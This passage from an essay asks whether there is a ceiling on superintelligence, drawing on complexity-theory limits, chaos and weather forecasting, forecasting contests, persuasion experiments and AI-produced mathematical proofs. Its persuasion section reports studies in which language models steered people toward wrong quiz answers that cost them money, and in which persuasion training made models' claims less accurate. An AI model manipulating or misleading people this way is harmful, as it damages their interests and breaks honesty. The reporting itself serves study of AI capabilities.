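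Their result spread to many other problems through reductions, which turn one problem into another. If problem A turns into problem B, a fast method for B gives a fast method for A. Researchers had mostly used reductions to argue that B must be hard because A seemed to be. The new algorithm applies to a problem about triangles in networks that many considered one of the most reliably hard in the field. Many limits that had seemed separate depended on a few shared assumptions, and once that problem became slightly easier, a long list of others did too, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures.

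Some earlier limits on 3SUM were proven, and the proofs are still correct. They show that any method that examines the numbers only by testing combinations of three at a time needs about n^2 steps. The new algorithm works differently, so these limits don't apply to it. A critic who relies on a proven limit therefore has to check that it covers every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of.

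### Limits that AI has proved

AI also strengthened some limits. On 6 October, OpenAI published its model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, for a large set of optimization problems, it is therefore NP-hard even to find an approximation slightly better than a standard technique provides.

One of these problems, Max Cut, is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that achieves, on average over its random choices, at least 87.8% of the best possible result on any network. Guaranteeing a higher percentage for every network is now known to be NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no mind will ever find a fast method with a better guarantee.

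This weakens the reply that people can always approximate what they can't solve exactly, since approximation also has limits. But the limit again concerns the worst cases, and a better mind could still do better on the networks that come up in practice. The possible gain is modest in any case, because the existing method gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, so even a perfect answer would be at most 14% better.

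The limit on Max Cut depends on P and NP being different, but a limit on matrix multiplication needs no such assumption. Matrix multiplication is a way of combining two tables of numbers, and the school method takes about n^3 steps for tables with n rows and n columns. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and by 2025 researchers had lowered the exponent to just under 2.372. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25 in October. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports that the company proved in November that no algorithm can go lower.

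Unusually, the gap between the best human method and the theoretical limit can be calculated here. For a table with a million rows, the best possible method needs about a fifth as many steps as the best human one, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson describes a similar result for the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. For a million samples, the standard method, which dates from the 1960s, takes only four or five times as many steps as the proven optimum, again ignoring constant factors.

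These examples favour the ceiling argument, because in both cases people had come fairly close to the best possible result. But both are narrow tasks that many able people had studied for decades, so they were likely to have little room left for improvement. They also show that a faster or better mind still has an advantage when the ceiling is near. People had been improving matrix multiplication for more than half a century, and AI then reached the best possible result and proved it optimal in papers dated less than two months apart.

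### What P versus NP would settle

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, though AI had solved a related problem. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%.

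Experts disagree about how soon the P versus NP question will be settled. Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because it would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails. One reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so being confident that AI will fail would mean being confident that people would fail for centuries. The reader also compared the problem to the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, whose proof had to account for every possible arrangement and must once have seemed just as hopeless.

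A proof of P ≠ NP would make many worst-case limits certain, but it would barely strengthen the ceiling argument, because nearly everyone already assumes those limits exist. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the problems people care about. If P = NP, the consequences would depend on the algorithm, which might be too slow to use. A practical algorithm would make an enormous range of problems easier, and people could run it as well as any superintelligence could.

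## Chaotic systems and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. Nobody can measure the present exactly, so even a mind with unlimited computing power couldn't predict such a system for long. Some critics of the speed argument see this as a limit on every mind, however fast or clever.

### How long a forecast lasts

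Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a system with a small error δ and can tolerate an error of up to Δ. If errors grow at a rate λ, the forecast stays useful for about

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

This time is the prediction horizon. (This λ is unrelated to the λ in the parallelism penalty.) Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability* that the horizon depends mainly on λ and only weakly on the two errors, because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio of the errors.

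If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and measuring ten times more precisely extends the prediction horizon by (ln 10)/0.35, or about 6.6 days. A millionfold improvement in precision adds only 40 days. Thinking speed doesn't appear in the formula. A faster mind could extend the horizon only indirectly, for example by getting a more accurate starting state out of the same instruments.

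Better measurement extends forecasts even less in turbulent fluids, because smaller errors grow faster. *Predictability in the large* finds that the growth rate there is proportional to 1/δ², so the time an error takes to grow from δ to Δ is proportional to Δ² − δ². A forecaster whose starting error is a tenth of the tolerable error already has 99% of the longest possible horizon, and perfect instruments would add only the last 1%. Under the first formula, by contrast, better measurement always extends the horizon a little. Much of the dispute about weather is over which formula better describes the atmosphere.

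### The pinball argument

In the AI Impacts essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind whose intelligence and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. They argue that such a mind could often predict a chaotic system only a little better than people can, because the task is so hard that no mind could do it well.

Heninger's example is pinball. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is 5 centimetres. Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, so they leave at slightly different angles. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at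 least

2L/R = 5

Each later bounce also multiplies the error by at least 5. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown 240 million times, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
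| The width of an atom (10^-10 metres) | 12 |
| 10^-17 metres | 22 |

AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as an absolute limit on precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which restricts how precisely a particle can have both a position and a velocity. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, that principle alone would allow a precision of about 10^-17 metres, a ten-millionth of an atom's width. The vibration of the atoms in the ball and disks would make such precision useless, but even if it were usable, it would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

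Heninger and Johnson accept that forecasters can often predict a chaotic system's statistics beyond the prediction horizon, such as how often something happens on average, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

They also argue that parts of the human brain can behave chaotically. If no simplified model of a chaotic neuron is good enough, simulating a brain could be much harder than people expect. A reply in the forum discussion *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that brains reliably achieve very improbable things, such as getting people to the Moon. Whatever allows this can't depend on details that have no predictable effect, so a random number generator could replace those details. The reply seems right for the speed argument, which doesn't need a copy of a particular person's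 brain.

### Where the two-week limit came from

Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. This limit comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to Edward Lorenz, who made chaos famous. In a computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, from which Charney's group extrapolated a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. In 1969, Lorenz suggested perhaps three weeks, but he was reluctant to name a maximum because he couldn't rigorously defend his assumptions. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* concludes that the limit is a reasonable extrapolation from early models, not a consequence of fundamental physics.

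If errors doubled every five days, they would grow only sevenfold in two weeks, and measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by more than 16 days. A permanent limit of two weeks therefore requires small errors to grow much faster than large ones, as they do in turbulence.

A 2019 study led by Fuqing Zhang supported the traditional figure. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reports his team's finding that forecasts for the middle latitudes were reliable up to nine or ten days ahead, and that new technology could add four or five more. The team assumed a tenfold reduction in the starting error. If that reduction adds five days, errors double about every day and a half.

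### Following the weather for a month

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* using GraphCast, an AI weather model. GraphCast takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own predictions as input. Google DeepMind trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations.

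Vonich and Hakim chose 732 starting times in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. For each one, they ran a forecast from the ERA5 snapshots and compared it with the later ERA5 data. Since GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each number in the starting snapshots affected the forecast's error. They changed the numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeated this hundreds of times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

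At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average and at least 77% less in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted forecasts of up to 32 days. These stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33. On average, the adjustments were no larger than the errors meteorologists typically make when estimating the state of the atmosphere.

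Vonich and Hakim found these starting conditions with hindsight, using the weather of the following weeks, which a forecaster doesn't know. This is like watching a pinball's whole path and then working out a launch that would reproduce it. They present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open question.

A perfect model would forecast the weather accurately if it started from the true state of the atmosphere. But GraphCast is far from perfect, and this version can't represent anything much smaller than 100 kilometres. If small disturbances ruin every large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should let such a crude model follow the real weather for a month. Vonich and Hakim infer that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than most meteorologists think.

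However, the adjustments may partly correct errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of this difference arises because Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two snapshots. But in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead of the starting conditions, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. A close fit to past weather therefore doesn't show whether the forecast errors came from the original measurements or the model.

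They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the corrections bring the starting conditions closer to the true state of the atmosphere.

Errors also grow in an unusual way in AI weather models. In the real atmosphere, according to the standard theory, the smallest errors grow fastest. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI models lack this effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. In the version of Pangu-Weather that predicts 24 hours at a time, small errors grow slowly, and forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. In the version that predicts one hour at a time, small errors grow much faster, as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts are useful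 for only 2 days. So an AI model may forecast better because it leaves out the motions that make errors grow, which makes such models unreliable for measuring how far ahead the atmosphere itself can be predicted.

The accepted limit may well be too low for large-scale weather, but this evidence doesn't establish by how much. The limit also depends on what people want to know. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It beat the leading physics-based system on several measures at five to six weeks ahead. Such a forecast might indicate whether a region will be unusually warm, but it couldn't indicate whether rain will fall on a particular afternoon.

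### Better hurricane forecasts

Recent hurricane forecasts show that people had not reached the limit of prediction, wherever it lies. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model for tropical cyclones, which its developers published in *Nature* in August 2026. The model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind pattern are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the pace of the previous 20 years, that improvement would have taken about a decade.

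The model uses a 28-kilometre grid, much coarser than specialists had thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength. Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands why this is enough. One possible reason, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that AI models learn the average effect of small motions without simulating each one.

This result shows that experts had missed at least a day of useful warning despite decades of work. A three-day forecast is well inside the two-week limit, so the result can't show where that limit lies. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that AI models are poor at forecasting extremes unlike anything in their training data.

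The hurricane model also helps emergency planners prepare for outcomes it can't rule out. It produced 50 possible futures for each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If a dangerous turn has a 1% chance of happening, a set of 50 futures will leave it out about 60% of the time, while a set of 1,000 will include it ten times on average.

### Control without long-range prediction

AI Impacts concludes from the pinball example that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy for something they can't predict. But it also says that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, and avoid the chaotic parts of the board. In the forum discussion *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader quotes the writer Gwern, who says professionals can play for days without losing a ball and that fatigue is their main limit. So although nobody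 can predict more than 12 bounces between the disks, this hardly limits how well a person can play, let alone a superintelligence.

Quick reactions can also replace long-range prediction. Suppose a device measured a ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudged the ball back on course. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction, and would be no larger after 12,000 bounces than after 12. The device would need to predict only one bounce ahead.

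A commenter in the same discussion argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can each make up for a lack of the others. Tokamaks, which are experimental fusion reactors, contain extremely chaotic plasma by adjusting it very quickly. A simpler example is Kapitza's pendulum, which balances upside down without any prediction as long as its pivot vibrates fast enough. A fast mind could similarly correct errors while they are still small, provided its sensors and motors are fast enough. The formula for the prediction horizon leaves out this advantage.

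Chaos limits control as well as prediction. Choosing the right push means predicting what it will do, so a single push can't reliably produce a chosen result beyond the prediction horizon. This is a problem for those who conclude that a superintelligence could steer chaotic systems almost effortlessly because a tiny push can have an enormous effect. One participant in the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay notes that the controller has to keep intervening, because a chaotic system soon drifts off course once contact is lost. Opponents who react quickly or make some of their choices at random would be even harder to control. Steering a hurricane would probably take detailed measurements over a huge area and many well-timed interventions, and nobody has managed it.

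An agent that can't steer a chaotic system can still choose plans that work in many possible futures. A town that builds strong houses and keeps its evacuation routes clear doesn't need to know the date of the next storm. A superintelligence might be no better than we are at predicting the weather on a given day next year, but much better at making sure the weather does little harm.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects more broadly that the argument from chaos would also imply that people can't plan successfully, yet they do so in the same chaotic world. To put the ceiling near the human level, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that anyone could use, and that no mind could find ways around the rest. People had not found nearly all of them in hurricane forecasting, at least, since Google DeepMind's model gained its extra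 day by learning from past weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 earlier storms.

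## Whether people are already near the limit in some tasks

Google DeepMind's hurricane model provided a day of warning that experts had missed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that many tasks leave this much room to improve on human performance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people are already close to the best possible performance in some important areas, and they name two where others can test the claim.

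### The near-ceiling claim

Narayanan and Kapoor count tools as part of human ability. People can do far more than their distant ancestors could, mostly because they have better tools. A fair comparison is therefore between AI and people with tools, including AI tools, rather than unaided people. By this standard, progress in AI raises human ability too.

They also consider games a misleading guide, because calculation speed matters more in them than in most tasks. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, state the thesis that "most tasks aren't like chess". The slides list three limits on human ability: computational limits in chess, intrinsic limits in writing and limits of knowledge in medical research. A faster mind gets past the limit in chess, but it can't deduce the results of a clinical trial that nobody has run.

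In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error from chance in the events themselves, and they think people already perform near that limit. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at either than trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools. Their wider view of AI could still hold if these predictions are wrong, since they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that its core is an account of how technology and society affect each other.

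### Why the limit might be higher

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They accept that every field has some irreducible error, but see no reason to think people have already reached it. They argue that there is no single human level, since the best forecaster in a city will usually beat the best in a village, and the best in the world will beat both. An observer might have taken professional pundits for the limit in 1980, the best individual forecasters in 2010, and teams of forecasters in 2020. They add that evolution did not select people for making slightly more accurate probability estimates.

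These points make it unlikely that the limit is exactly at the level of the best people, but they don't show how far above that level it is. Alexander and his colleagues compare Narayanan and Kapoor to someone who sees the fastest sprinter reach 25 miles an hour and mistakes that for the speed of light. But a machine can outrun a sprinter because it doesn't have the limits of a human body, whereas part of the limit on forecasting comes from the unpredictability of events, which applies to machines too.

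In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to counting what people can do with AI as human ability, because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. After losing to a computer, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By her account, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. This suggests that a better test of whether people are keeping up is whether a person working with an AI still outperforms the AI alone.

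She also cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy stayed at about 40% for years before AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. The earlier scores came from research groups that already used computers. So even with tools, people were far from the limit on this task, which is not a timed game.

### Chess and Go

Chess, unlike noughts and crosses, left a lot of room to improve on the best human players. According to the blog Second Thoughts, IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 custom chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997, with two wins, three draws and one loss. At that time, a one-pawn handicap would have put the human back in front. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the best programs can now give top players a handicap of 2.4 pawns. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster.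 The programs have been gaining the third pawn a little more slowly than the first two, but he sees no clear plateau yet.

Games between programs give a different impression, because most of them are draws. In 2018 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, according to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). It won 96% of the games that had a winner, but the draws left it only about 50 rating points ahead.

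Most experts think that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player who almost never makes a losing mistake is near the limit on results, because even a perfect opponent would rarely beat them. Frequent draws between the strongest programs suggest that they are near this limit. But the same programs keep beating people from worse and worse starting positions, so handicap matches can show room for improvement that evenly started matches don't.

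Go has almost no draws because the standard rules give one side an extra half point, so ratings can keep rising. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rates several generations of Google DeepMind's programs on one scale. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, reached 5,185 and beat that version 100 games to none. A gap of 1,446 points means odds of about 4,000 to one. People had studied Go for thousands of years and still had at least that much room to improve.

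These programs also help to separate speed from judgement. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of only 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, and searching through possible continuations added more than 2,000 points. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that fast calculation matters a great deal in games. But in chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish because it judged positions better, even though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million.

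Another, more important way games are unusual is that a program can play millions of practice games, learn from each result immediately and harm nobody by losing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of training, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars took about 20 years of careful road trials and still had gaps. This difference affects how soon AI can improve on human performance in a task, but not how much room for improvement there is.

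### The noise in forecasting scores

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Let p be the chance of an event given everything that anyone could know in advance, and let q be the forecast. The expected score is then

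(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part is the irreducible error, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. For an event with a 70% chance, this error is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, so being wrong by ten percentage points makes the score less than 5% worse.

Luck can easily hide a difference that small. If one forecaster always said 70% for such events and another always said 60%, it would take about 340 questions before the better one's expected lead was twice the typical chance variation. Most forecasting contests have far fewer questions. When AI and the best people get similar scores, they may be equally good, or the contest may have too few questions to show which is better.

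### AI and the best human forecasters in 2026

Superforecasters are people who have consistently made unusually accurate predictions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with them. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model (lower scores are better). It projected that, if the pace of improvement held, AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

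The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed a little early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. It was also the first named system to rank above them on questions from prediction markets, which often need judgement about one-off events. On questions generated from databases, where looking up past rates helps a lot, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in the preliminary results.

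Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how much this means. In the spring, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' score on market questions at 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059, which means the AI's error was about 50% larger. In *Not So Fast*, the firm objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the same warning about its human baseline and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The superforecasters' score on market questions is also based on only 57 resolved questions.

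The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
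| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last result is nearly a tie. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points, so the bots could be somewhat better or worse than the professionals. That margin is too small to explain the large deficits of early 2025. Four of the ten professionals also individually beat every bot.

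Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest of about fifty questions, and a bot came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build forecasting bots, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places.

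Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting had not failed by early December 2026. AI had caught up with the best people on standard questions, but nobody had shown that it was clearly more accurate. If human forecasters are near the limit, AI scores should level off near the level of the best people. The two Metaculus results from 2026 are consistent with a plateau, but also with steady progress and some noise. In July, Alexander called forecasting a great test case and expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

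AI forecasters are less reliable on other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in the law would affect crime. Forecasts of AI progress are poor too. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. One surprise doesn't prove a forecast was bad, but Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

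### How much better a forecaster could be

The best evidence for a nearby limit comes from a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film earnings. The markets combined the knowledge of many well-informed people, so perhaps the models had already captured most of what anyone could predict.

Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that sport is deliberately hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people wouldn't watch a contest with a known winner. Knowing which teams were playing and how good they were improved the football forecasts only twice as much as switching to a prediction market did. World events vary more. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.04 Brier points worse than the best human forecasts in the sports data, and 0.13 points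 worse on Metaculus.

He then makes three rough guesses at where AI might stop improving. On the scale he uses, the average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column assumes that a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens.

| AI's gain over the best people is as large as the gain from | AI's final score | AI's average forecast for the event |
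|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Professional superforecasters to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| Human champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

A rise in the average from 50% to 54% can reflect much larger differences in individual forecasts. A well-calibrated AI, whose 64% forecasts come true 64% of the time, would average 54% by saying 64% for some events and 36% for others. Its average would be below 64% because some forecasts would lean the wrong way. Even so, someone who could buy a bet worth 64 cents for 50 cents would make a very good living. To average 62%, the AI would typically have to say about 75% or 25%.

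Alexander calls these figures napkin mathematics and gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. The table can't settle whether it will, because each row assumes the size of the gain. It does show that AI could be clearly better than every human forecaster without removing most of the uncertainty about the future.

### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion mostly measure changes of opinion, which is an easier test than getting people to act against their own interests. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had discussed the issue with an AI with those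 who had not.

The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add about 5 if the trend continued. Extra training aimed at persuasion helped more, raising the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both worked mainly by getting the model to make more factual claims, and the claims became less accurate as a result.

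Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared AI with people in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice about 68% of the time and followed human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for success, about 60% of the time. Claude was also better than the human persuaders at steering participants towards wrong answers, which cost the participants money.

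That comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but the stakes were small and the human persuaders had no special training. An experienced fraudster or negotiator might have done much better. These experiments show that it is possible to be more persuasive than ordinary people, as a 2024 model already was. They don't show how much room for improvement there is beyond the most persuasive people.

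### Mathematics in 2026

AI has gone furthest beyond the human record in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The three that OpenAI withdrew the next day contained a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

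The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. Mathematicians had not solved these problems, so any success went beyond what people had achieved. Most of the failures followed a single prompt, so the figure doesn't establish a limit. But the list probably included some problems that few people had seriously tried, and solving one of those is weaker evidence of room for improvement beyond human ability than solving a famous problem.

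The Riemann hypothesis is about as famous as a problem can be. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and the hypothesis implies that for all but small x the estimate is wrong by less than

√x ln x / 8π

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. If it is true, it limits the error in an estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate would be off by no more than 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

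AI first proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which allows larger errors. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through that proof and that one called its implications "staggering". The full result came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a proof of roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

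Nobody has yet produced a version of the proof that people can follow. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading the Lean code at one line per second, 40 hours a week, would take more than two years. Mathematicians often find shorter proofs after the first, and one may exist here. Until someone finds it, they know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why.

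Progress has been less dramatic in the search for unusual elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's rank measures how rich a supply of solutions it has in whole numbers and fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a maximum, so they can't tell whether 32 is close to one.

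### Better thinking or more of it

The elliptic curve records seem to come from speed and numbers, since the searchers applied a known method on a larger scale. Much of AI's advantage in forecasting is similar. Alexander asked one AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. It estimated the chance at 7%, another company's AI put it at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. As far as anyone can tell, the AI was no more accurate, but a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars.

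Speed can be valuable even without greater accuracy. The founder of a forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. A person might take hours to find and analyse one mispriced bet, while an AI can go through hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already taken the easy profits. Simply using more bots helped less. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

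Mathematics offers better evidence of a gain in quality. Claude found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm in 14 million tokens, which a skilled typist would need about 36 working weeks to type. Together, the specialists who had worked on the problem must have spent far more time than that. The amount of thought therefore can't explain why Claude succeeded where they had not, unless there were many failed attempts not counted in that figure. Claude may have had better ideas, or it may have known more of the relevant mathematics than any one specialist. Speeding up a human mathematician wouldn't provide either advantage.

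The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The suggestion is evidence of quality, and the 17 million lines took more work than any person could have done. The proof also came from a person working with a tool, which is the combination Narayanan and Kapoor say we should measure. OpenAI's October results fit that description less well, because for most problems people contributed only a single prompt to the search.

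### Where the headroom is

The most measured room to improve on human performance is in chess, Go, predicting protein structures and mathematical proof. In all four, a program can learn from clear answers or check its own work, which makes it easier to surpass people and to prove that it has. There is least room in noughts and crosses and in narrow problems such as matrix multiplication, where specialists had already come close to a proven limit.

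So far there is little evidence that AI can forecast world events much better than the best people, but it has only just reached their level, and the contests are too small to detect a modest lead. AI is moderately more persuasive than ordinary people, but nobody has measured how far the best human persuaders are from the limit. The same is true of writing, running a company and choosing which scientific question to pursue. These tasks have no agreed score, let alone an estimate of the highest possible one, so we can only guess whether people are near the limit or far below it.

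## Whether present methods will stop short

AI could stall long before it reaches any limit from physics, logic or chance, because today's methods may have limits of their own. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough".

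Genewein and colleagues agree that larger text predictors alone would not reach even AGI. But they point out that developers have already added a great deal to text prediction, including training on practice tasks, longer reasoning and tool use. They think these methods might develop smoothly into AGI and beyond, or meet an obstacle that requires a new approach.

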